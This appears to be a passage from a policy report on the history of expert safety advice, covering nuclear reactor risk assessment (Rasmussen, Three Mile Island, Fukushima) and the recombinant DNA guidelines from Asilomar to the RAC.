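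The Michigan reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, although nobody was hurt. The committee had been right that nobody yet knew enough to promise safety. But the melting doesn't prove that the AEC was wrong to allow construction, since the company had run years of tests before the accident.

Bowen and colleagues credit the committee with several practical changes. In 1959 it would not accept an experimental reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1964 it worried that pressure might eject a control rod from a reactor in Connecticut, and manufacturers changed their designs to prevent this. In 1966 it complained that too little work had gone into planning for emergencies. When Congress split up the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear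 Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, the committee moved to the new agency "intact", according to the NRC.

The committee looked for faults in individual reactor designs and asked for repairs. It did not tell Congress or the public how likely a disaster was across the whole industry, and by the early 1970s people wanted a numerical estimate of that risk.

### How the Rasmussen report reached its number

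In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study of accident risks in the two main types of American reactor, both water-cooled. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen was independent in name, but the work took place mainly at AEC headquarters, an AEC official ran it from day to day, and about ten of the staff were AEC employees.

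American reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the risk of a melt was below about 1 in 67 per reactor per year, so any much lower estimate had to come from calculation.

Rasmussen's team broke each possible accident into steps whose likelihood they could estimate separately. They began with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and drew an *event tree* that branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Each path through the tree is one possible course of the accident. The much simplified tree below uses invented numbers and starts with a small pipe break that happens once in 1,000 reactor-years.

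| Emergency cooling | Containment building | Result | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.9984) | Not needed | No melting | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails (0.0016) | Holds (0.9) | Core melts, small release | 1 in 690,000 |
| Fails (0.0016) | Fails (0.1) | Core melts, large release | 1 in 6.3 million |

Each path's frequency is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probabilities along its branches. For the bottom row, this is 0.001 × 0.0016 × 0.1.

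The figure of 0.0016 comes from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the electricity fails, or if the operators switch the cooling off by mistake. Each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, because probabilities multiply at an "and" in the tree. The electricity fails 5 times in 10,000, and the operators make their mistake 10 times in 10,000. Small probabilities can be added at an "or", so the total is 16 in 10,000.

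The example also shows how such a calculation can go wrong. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that affects both pumps, such as a bad maintenance procedure, the chance of losing both is about ten times what the multiplication gives. If frightened operators switch off the cooling 1 time in 20 instead of 1 time in 1,000, the core melts about 30 times as often. The tree also leaves out any failure that the analysts did not think of.

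After listing the ways a core could melt, the team sorted the results by how much radioactivity would escape. The NRC's *Releases from Containment* (1975), an excerpt from one of the study's appendices, lists nine release categories for one type of reactor and five for the other. Further calculations used weather and population data to estimate the deaths, illnesses and property damage each release would cause.

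Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt somewhere in the country each year. The team expected most melts to kill few people or none. The worst accident it considered would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness, according to *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, a page by the Canadian campaign group CCNR. That death toll was almost the same as in WASH-740, but the new study also estimated the accident's probability, at about 1 in a billion per reactor-year.

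Few people read the main report, which was thousands of pages long with its appendices. In a chart in the executive summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill a large number of people. Fires, air crashes, dam failures and similar accidents were about 10,000 times more likely to do so. The summary put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

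According to a footnote, these comparisons counted only people who died soon after the accident. The chart left out the cancers that would appear decades later, which in the worst case would kill more than ten times as many people. The summary also claimed that its nuclear probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five either way, a narrow margin for events that had never happened.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

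Critics attacked the report at once. In 1977, after pressure from Congress, the NRC asked a group of outside scientists to review it. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group. It reported in September 1978 that event trees and fault trees were a sound method and a real advance, and that the NRC should use them more to decide which hazards deserved attention.

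The Lewis group could not tell whether the Rasmussen report's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were greatly understated, because the data on component failures were poor and nobody had a good way to estimate failures with a common cause. They also found that the executive summary described the report poorly and that people had misused it to argue that reactor risks were acceptable. These criticisms are more useful than saying Rasmussen was wrong, because they distinguish the limits of the calculation from theways its sponsors wanted to use it.

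In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Newspapers took this as a rejection of the whole study.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, and a gauge suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

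Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, minor upsets and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the sudden break of the largest pipe, the accident regulators had mostly planned for. The study had not predicted the exact accident at Three Mile Island, but anyone who used it to set priorities would have looked harder at accidents of that kind. Its summary was too pessimistic in assuming that the containment building would eventually fail after a core melt. At Three Mile Island the building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

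There had been more specific warnings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. The reactor was at low power, they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and no damage followed. That year an ACRS member, Jesse Ebersole, asked during the review of another plant whether the water gauge might mislead operators in this way. Nobody had to follow up the answer, and neither the question nor the Davis-Besse incident led the NRC to warn the operators at Three Mile Island.

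A single accident, at Three Mile Island, could not show whether Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then, so his estimate implied about a 2% chance of a core melt in that time, or 10% at the top of his error range. But the accident ended the argument over whether his method, probabilistic risk assessment, was useful. The NRC returned to it, and in 1988 told every plant operator to search its own reactors for weak points.

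### The Flowers report on plutonium and waste

British advisers were meanwhile examining a danger that does not depend on an accident. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of outside experts, published *Nuclear Power and the Environment* in September 1976. Its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, was also a part-time member of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the country's reactor research. That link seems to have made the report harder to dismiss, though it could have made it less critical.

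Above all, the commission recommended that Britain not commit itself to a large nuclear programme until someone had shown beyond reasonable doubt that long-lived waste could be contained safely for the indefinite future. It was also worried about the fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium and uses it as fuel. An economy that ran on breeders would move large amounts of plutonium around the country. Terrorists might steal enough for a crude bomb, and the security measures needed to stop them might threaten civil liberties. The commission put no probability on these risks, but it thought Britain should avoid relying on plutonium for as long as possible.

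The government replied in May 1977 with a white paper that accepted much of the argument. It gave the environment department responsibility for waste policy, and in 1978 it set up a new advisory committee on waste. But it did not accept that nuclear power should wait. In 1978, after a public inquiry, ministers approved a large plant at Windscale to separate plutonium from used fuel. In 1979 a new government announced plans for about ten more reactors.

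Mostly because of cost, Britain built only one of those reactors and gave up on commercial fast breeders. The waste problem turned out much as the commission had feared. Half a century later Britain still has no deep repository, and it holds about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, which the government decided in 2025 to turn into a form suitable for disposal. No one has stolen any to make a bomb. The commission therefore gave good advice about waste, which was a slow, predictable problem, but there is no way to tell whether it overstated the risk of terrorism or helped to reduce it.

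### Fukushima

In July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term earthquake forecast for the Pacific coast. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 that caused a large tsunami could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no historical record of one. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

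The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, where it had planned for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers applied the forecast to the site and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres. The ground around the reactor buildings was 10 metres above the sea. Instead of ordering new defences, TEPCO's managers asked a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method. They did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011.

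Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami of roughly 14 metres over the site. The water flooded the emergency generators and switchgear, and three cores melted. One wave had disabled units that were supposed to back each other up, the kind of common-cause failure the Lewis group had worried about.

In 2012 the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called it "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulators had come to serve the industry they oversaw. They belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as American reactor regulators had once belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted it.

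TEPCO's defenders argue that the forecast was weak. The state body that made it rated its confidence in parts of it as fairly low, and another government council left the Fukushima scenario out of its disaster plans. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. It found that a sea wall built to the forecast would probably not have stopped the real tsunami, which was much larger than the forecast one and came from a different direction. In 2025 the court also upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives.

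These are reasonable points about legal liability, but they don't justify three years of waiting. Watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have cost far less than a sea wall and might have helped against a wave of any size. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. Even if the forecast had only a one in ten chance of being right, the risk would still have been about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is four times Rasmussen's figure for a core melt from all causes.

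### Britain's advice to its citizens in Tokyo

While the Fukushima reactors were still overheating in March 2011, the British government had to decide whether to tell its citizens to leave Tokyo, about 230 kilometres away. It called together the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) under John Beddington, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. On 15 March, four days after the earthquake, Beddington explained the group's view to Britons in Japan by telephone from London, and the embassy published the transcript.

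In SAGE's reasonable worst-case scenario, a core would melt and explode, throwing radioactive material about 500 metres into the air, and the serious danger would be confined to about 30 kilometres from the plant. At Chernobyl in 1986, a graphite fire lifted material to about 9,000 metres for days, and even there the worst direct effects were fairly local. Beddington concluded that radiation was no reason to leave Tokyo. Over the next few days he also discussed a worse case, in which the wind blew straight towards the city, and thought that staying indoors for a while would be enough.

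Other governments were more cautious. France had already suggested that its citizens leave the Tokyo area, and the United States told Americans to stay 80 kilometres from the plant. The Foreign Office followed SAGE's advice only in part. It kept the embassy open, but on 17 March it told Britons in Tokyo to consider leaving, citing the situation at the plant and possible disruption to supplies and transport.

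The advice proved accurate. Radiation in Tokyo rose slightly and fell again, and the city's only notable restriction was a brief warning not to give tap water to babies. Some of this was luck. On 25 March Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the prime minister a secret worst-case scenario in which used fuel burned in the open and people as far away as 250 kilometres might want to move. Kondo's task was to describe what could happen if nearly everything failed, while SAGE's was to judge what was plausible enough to plan for. SAGE could also draw on a good understanding of how radioactive material spreads and thins out with distance, an advantage few advisers on rare disasters have.

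### Predicted and observed core melts

Power reactors worldwide have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been about one. The usual count is five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This suggests a true rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years, at the edge of his error range.

How strongly this counts against the estimate depends on whether one counts reactors or accidents. If the five melts were independent, the chance of seeing five or more when the expected number is one would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused three of them. Counting accidents gives three events, and the chance of three or more is about 8%, which is unlikely but not absurd. With only three events, the 95% range for the true rate runs from roughly 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300.

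Rasmussen also studied only American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s. Chernobyl's reactor had a different design and no full containment building, so it arguably doesn't belong in the comparison. The United States has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's figure were right, the chance of at least one in that time would be 22%. Critics reply that the count leaves out partial melts in early reactors, including the one in Michigan, and that a government deciding whether to build reactors cares about the ones people actually run. Supporters of nuclear power answer that operators have fixed many faults since 1979, so the historical average overstates today's risk.

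These points all have some merit, and together they mean that half a century of experience has established the rate at best to within a factor of about ten. The estimate was probably too low, but by much less than if the experts had been badly wrong. The Lewis group's criticism of its error bounds has held up better than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues would add to the calculated risk the chance that the argument behind it was flawed. In this case, that chance came mostly from human behaviour and from shared causes such as flooding.

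### Cutting back the safeguards committee

The ACRS still reviews new American reactors. In 2023 it had 12 part-time members and cost $5.4 million, mostly for its federal support staff. The NRC fully adopted, or planned to adopt, about 85% of its recommendations that year. In a May 2025 executive order to speed up nuclear licensing, the White House told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

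Bowen and colleagues doubt that the committee was causing much delay. For reactor licences and permits issued since 2000, its reviews typically took about 3% to 11% of the total time. They accept that the committee need not re-examine designs it has already approved, but they want it, rather than the NRC's commissioners, to decide which cases to skip. The commissioners have less technical knowledge and would rely on staff who might not want their work checked. Commissioners' jobs have also become less secure. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without cause in 2025, and others have told Congress they fear the same.

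The NRC carried out the order through a rule published on 17 November 2026. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule in the agency's announcement, saying that it reflects the committee's mission of advising on new technologies (reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

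*The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, reports that the committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend the life of existing reactors. The NRC expects 85 such applications. Dropping these reviews is fairly easy to defend, and Bowen and colleagues had themselves suggested revisiting the requirement. But the reviews take only about 90 hours each. Gayed reports a much larger saving, 73,100 hours, from ending the committee's regular review of the NRC's safety research.

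The rule also ends the committee's freedom to choose its own subjects. The existing regulation, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* in the eCFR, lets it review general safety questions on its own initiative, a power most federal advisory committees lack. According to Gayed, it will now need the commission's approval. The law still guarantees that the committee will review every new reactor and that its reports will be public. But small leaks, misleading gauges and floods that disable every generator at once are problems that affect many plants, and a committee that waits for individual applications is less likely to find them.

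## Advice on recombinant DNA, 1973 to 2026

### The fear of hybrid bacteria

The scientists who wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments were the first to ask whether the work was safe, before anyone had been harmed and before the government had asked for advice. Reactor advisers, by contrast, judged machines that companies already wanted to build.

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA at chosen points with proteins called restriction enzymes. One enzyme, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, which join to the ends of any DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher could splice a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium would then copy the gene every time it divided. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut.

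The worry had begun in 1971, when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. That June, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned him to object that such bacteria could grow in people's intestines. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg asked other scientists what they thought and postponed that part of the work. Millions of people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and nobody had found extra cancers among them. That was reassuring about the virus, but it did not show whether its genes would be safe inside a gut bacterium.

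By early 1975, one group of scientists had listed three ways in which animal DNA in bacteria might cause harm. The bacteria might use a foreign gene to make a poison. The gene might make them more virulent or let them live somewhere new. Or the foreign DNA might enter and change the cells of a plant, an animal or a person. All three were conjectures, and testing them often meant doing the experiments that people feared.

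### The letter and the moratorium

In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting in New England, how the enzyme EcoRI had been used to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the participants still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter. The letter warned of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked the academy to set up a committee.

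The academy asked Berg to lead the committee, and he chose its other members. Seven scientists met for one day in April 1974. In July they published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or a toxin-making ability they lacked, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to appoint an advisory committee. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) on 7 October 1974.

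Berg's committee gave no probability of disaster and had no basis for one. It asked for a limited pause in research while scientists learned more. The pause lasted about seven months and did not affect most of molecular biology.

### Asilomar

The committee had also called for an international meeting, which Berg organised at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. He decided the final list of invitees, which included about 90 American scientists and 60 from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

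David Baltimore, another of the organisers, told the participants in his opening speech that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. He also excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes from the programme. The discussion concentrated on whether an experiment might accidentally release something dangerous.

A working group on plasmids proposed elaborate restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked for a show of hands from members who had experience handling organisms that could cause one. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it without such rules. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge suggested that researchers use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Virus specialists stayed up that night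 and had a design on paper by morning.

On the third evening, lawyers described how an injured worker might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labour might end up with final authority over the research. The scientists then became keener to agree among themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and in the morning the participants voted overwhelmingly for the proposition "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg called the final vote on the statement at lunchtime. Only four or five people opposed it, among them Watson and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen, who protested that he had not seen the wording.

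*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the conference's published statement, was based on the principle that more dangerous experiments required stricter containment. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the agreement as interim rules.

### How the guidelines worked

The RAC took most of a year to turn the principle into rules. Nearly all its members were biologists, though it soon added a professor of government. In December 1975 the members compared three drafts line by line and voted on each difference. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director in July 1975, held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June. They took effect the same day for NIH's laboratories, grantees and contractors, according to NIH (1976).

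The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. One, physical containment, had four levels. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, and P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and low air pressure to keep germs from drifting out. P4 was for the most hazardous work the rules allowed. Time's *Doomsday* described one P4 laboratory in Maryland, a white trailer behind barbed wire. It had airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets that workers could reach into only through attached gloves.

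Biological containment had three levels, which depended on the bacteria and the plasmid or virus that carried the foreign DNA. EK1 combined *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut, with a carrier that rarely moves to other bacteria. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the carrier until no more than one in 100 million copies of a test gene would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same result in animals or people as well as in laboratory tests.

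Researchers then looked up the source of their DNA. The strictest rules applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which they chopped up an organism's entire DNA and put all the pieces into bacteria without knowing what each piece did. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the requirements, including these:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
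|---|---|
| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

A team that wanted to clone a chicken gene from a mixture of all the chicken's DNA needed a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria. If it first purified the gene to 99% and showed that no harmful genes were present, it could lower one of these requirements by one level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

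DNA from primates ranked highest because its genes were the most likely to work in humans, and because primate tissue might hide viruses that infect people. This was a sensible guess, but nobody had measured the danger. The two barriers were meant to back each other up, but carelessness could defeat both, since the same laboratory might spill a culture and use the wrong strain.

The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including cloning the genes for botulinum toxin and deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. Some permitted work was also difficult. In January 1977 no EK3 system existed, so anyone who wanted to clone a mixture of human genes needed one of the few P4 laboratories. Roy Curtiss, a member of the RAC, developed the first EK2 bacterium, a strain called χ1776, so the committee had to advise on a colleague's work.

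### The British system

Britain had begun seeking advice at the same time. A working party under the botanist Eric Ashby reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, that the techniques promised large benefits and that proper containment could control the hazards. A second working party, under the microbiologist Robert Williams, drew up a code of practice in 1976. The code recommended four levels of physical containment. Unlike the NIH guidelines, it had no fixed list assigning every experiment to a level, and it banned no experiments outright.

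A central committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), was to consider each proposal, including the skill of the staff and the state of the laboratory, and build up a kind of case law. *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) describes how GMAG differed from the RAC. GMAG's 19 members were eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists representing laboratory workers, four people representing the public interest, two managers and a chairman, Gordon Wolstenholme. By February 1978 it had received 102 proposals from 27 centres. Four proposals needed the highest level of containment and 31 the lowest.

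Ministers still controlled the appointments. After two years the education department asked Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science and one of the more critical public members, to stand down for "balance and continuity". The explanation was not very convincing, because he wanted to stay and two of the other three public members already wanted to leave.

The British system had legal force from August 1978, when regulations under a health and safety act required everyone, including companies, to notify GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive of planned experiments. NIH had no power to require this. Its guidelines were not law, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, but companies without federal money followed them voluntarily.

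A smallpox outbreak the same month allows a comparison with another British committee, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which consisted only of specialists. In 1976 its inspector visited a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University and overlooked the lack of an airlock, a shower and changing facilities because he trusted the experienced virologist who ran it. In August 1978 a photographer at the university caught smallpox and died, and the virologist killed himself. Investigators never established beyond doubt how the virus reached the photographer. The government later added trade unionists to the committee. They might also have missed the lack of an airlock, but they would have had less reason to defer to the virologist's reputation.

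### Scoring an experiment

In 1978 GMAG proposed a scoring system based on an idea of Brenner's. Cottam, in *Risk Assessment and Control in Biotechnology*, explains the version that its successor used. Assessors gave an experiment three values:

- *access*, the chance that the organism would colonise someone's body;
- *expression*, how active the inserted gene was likely to be;
- *damage*, how much harm the gene's product could do.

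Each value was 1 or a negative power of ten, and the assessors multiplied them:

risk = access × expression × damage

The product of the values for access, expression and damage determined the level of containment. Suppose a team puts a human hormone gene into a disabled strain of *E. coli*. If the illustrative values are 10⁻⁶ for access, 10⁻³ for expression and 10⁻³ for damage, the product is 10⁻¹². If the team uses an ordinary gut strain instead, access rises to 1 and the product to 10⁻⁶, a million times higher. If it keeps the disabled strain but clones the gene for a powerful toxin, damage rises to 1 and the product to 10⁻⁹.

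The scheme improved on asking whether the DNA came from a chicken or a monkey, because it considered what the gene would do and how the team could make the work safer. But the values were mostly expert guesses, and a score of 10⁻¹² looked far more exact than it was. Multiplying the values also treated the three factors as independent, though an inserted gene might help the bacteria colonise the gut. The University of York now tells researchers in its safety guidance not to rely on the scheme, because it often failed to indicate the right containment, especially for newer and more complex modifications.

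### The evidence that changed scientists' minds

In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. The group included doctors and bacteriologists who studied intestinal disease, expertise that the plasmid group at Asilomar had lacked.

The K-12 strain of E. coli came from a patient in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories for half a century. It lacked several features that disease-causing strains use to attach to the gut and resist the body's defences. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared within days. Researchers had even tried and failed to make it dangerous by adding genes from bacteria that cause disease, so it looked very unlikely that a toad gene would make it dangerous by accident.

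Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, wrote to Fredrickson in July that the participants agreed unanimously that K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen in this way. That conclusion has held up, but it did not cover every danger. Some participants wrote that a plasmid might still move from K-12 to hardier bacteria in the gut, or that a worker might fall ill without starting an epidemic. Gorbach's letter circulated while Congress was debating new laws, but the full proceedings did not appear until 1978.

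Much of the evidence also predated the meeting. Anderson and another British scientist had presented data at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the plasmid group had also considered such calculations, but that the debate moved too fast for people to think them through. The RAC could probably have relaxed some of its rules earlier if Berg had invited more infectious disease specialists.

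Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then directly tested Pollack's worry about virus genes inside bacteria. They chose polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice and leaves antibodies in their blood but does not appear to infect humans.

1. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid, and in other tests into the DNA of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria.
2. They put the plasmids into weakened *E. coli*.
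3. They fed the bacteria to mice or injected them, in doses far above the few hundred or few thousand that a person might swallow in a laboratory accident.
4. They later tested the mice for antibodies, which would show that polyoma had escaped from the bacteria and multiplied.

Under the 1976 rules, work with animal viruses required P4 containment and EK2 bacteria, so the researchers had to wait for a suitable laboratory. They published their results in Science in March 1979. The live bacteria did not infect any mice. Purified plasmids with a single copy of the virus's DNA caused infection only after the researchers cut that DNA free with an enzyme, because the plasmid interrupts the ring of DNA that the virus needs to multiply.

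Two copies of the viral DNA placed end to end behaved differently, because they can recombine and release a complete ring. Some of this material infected mice when the researchers injected it, though much less efficiently than the virus itself. Later, some newborn hamsters developed tumours after injections of recombinant material. Putting a virus into bacteria therefore made it much less dangerous in these tests, but not always harmless.

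Critics thought that NIH had chosen the test for its political effect. Grist quotes the transcript of a planning meeting in which one scientist spoke of "molecular politics, not molecular biology" and others argued against using known pathogens, which would have been a more severe test. The historian Susan Wright rightly emphasizes these remarks. Science published the hamster tests, with their worrying tumour results, in September 1979, so Grist is wrong to report that the results never appeared in a major journal. The test's main limitation was that one mouse virus in weakened bacteria could not represent every gene and host.

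### Relaxing the rules, 1978 to 1982

By 1978 American scientists had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA without any sign of harm. Under the statistical rule of three, that record was still consistent with a risk of about 1 in 80 per study, so the case for relaxing the rules depended mainly on what scientists had learned about K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli.

NIH issued its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978, effective January 1979. It eased containment for experiments with E. coli K-12, set out a procedure for later changes and gave universities more responsibility for enforcement. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, had NIH add lay members to its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and a former congressman, Ray Thornton, became the committee's chairman. NIH then revised the rules roughly every three months. By 1980 most K-12 experiments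 needed only the lowest containment, and in 1981 NIH exempted most of them from the guidelines.

Some of Asilomar's organisers, including Baltimore, now wanted the remaining rules made voluntary. The RAC kept them compulsory for NIH grantees in 1982 but simplified them and left most supervision to local committees. In Britain, a committee under the Health and Safety Executive replaced GMAG in 1984.

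### Whether it was a success

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* concludes that in three decades of research nobody had accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. This is good evidence that the work was safer than scientists had feared, but it doesn't show that the guidelines made it safe, because the record would look the same if the hazard had never existed.

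Fredrickson argues that neither the lack of harm nor the later benefits should count in judging Asilomar, because its participants could not have known about either. That is the right test, and by it the pause was justified, because tumour viruses were a known danger, *E. coli* lives in people, and few of the scientists involved knew much about infectious disease. The delay to research was also modest. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir that the rules set research back by two or three years at most.

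The rules were slow to change at first. The 1976 guidelines were to be reviewed every year but contained no clear procedure for doing so, and Walters thinks this may have been a bigger problem than their initial strictness. The first major relaxation took two and a half years. Once a procedure existed, the guidelines were much easier to revise than a law would have been. Fredrickson also concedes in his preface that the rules agreed at Asilomar made it harder to find out how large the risks were.

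Public trust came later than the usual story suggests. After Asilomar, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents examined it. The panel heard months of evidence and in January 1977 recommended letting the research continue with a few extra safeguards. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none became law. It probably helped build trust that the RAC met in public and published its records, and that NIH eventually gave outsiders seats on it. The Asilomar scientists had done little of this. A watchdog group, Science for the People, had sent them an open letter asking for public participation, but they never formally discussed the letter.

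The RAC's record on independence was good on publication but poor on private interests. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH could not both fund the research and police it, the same conflict that had troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Stanford's biochemists alone held NIH grants of about $1.4 million for recombinant DNA projects. It also quoted Rowe, who sat on the RAC and ran its best-known safety test, on what the technique meant to young geneticists: "You're dead if you don't do it." Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out.

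Walters accepts that separating funding from oversight is better in theory, but argues that combining them worked because researchers who broke the rules could lose their grants. NIH punished at least one researcher this way. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without permission, and Fredrickson restricted his funding. But the threat of losing grants could not deter companies that didn't need them.

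Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge panel and later on the RAC, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists had reduced a broad social question to a technical one about containment, and that their opinion of the hazards had shifted further than the evidence justified. Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) put more weight on the growth of the biotechnology industry and on scientists' lobbying. Fredrickson described officials as protecting both the public and the freedom of research. These accounts are partly compatible, since scientists had strong motives to relax the rules and were also right about K-12. Britain relaxed its rules over the same period despite having unions on its committee, which counts against the idea that American scientists simply captured their own regulator. However, British ministers also worried about losing the industry to America.

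Baltimore's agenda for Asilomar made the problem manageable by leaving out weapons, an omission that looks worse with time. Five Soviet scientists attended, and at about that time their government was starting a huge secret programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons. A civilian conference could hardly have stopped the programme, but nobody else took responsibility for the issue. The American government had no standing committee on the deliberate misuse of biology until it created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004.

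### Gene therapy and the end of the RAC

As laboratory work became routine, the RAC turned to gene therapy, the insertion of genes into patients. In 1985 one of its working groups finished a list of questions for researchers to answer about each trial. The first authorised human gene transfer experiment took place at NIH in 1990. The danger was now to individual patients rather than to everyone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviewed the trials, but in private, while the RAC discussed them in public.

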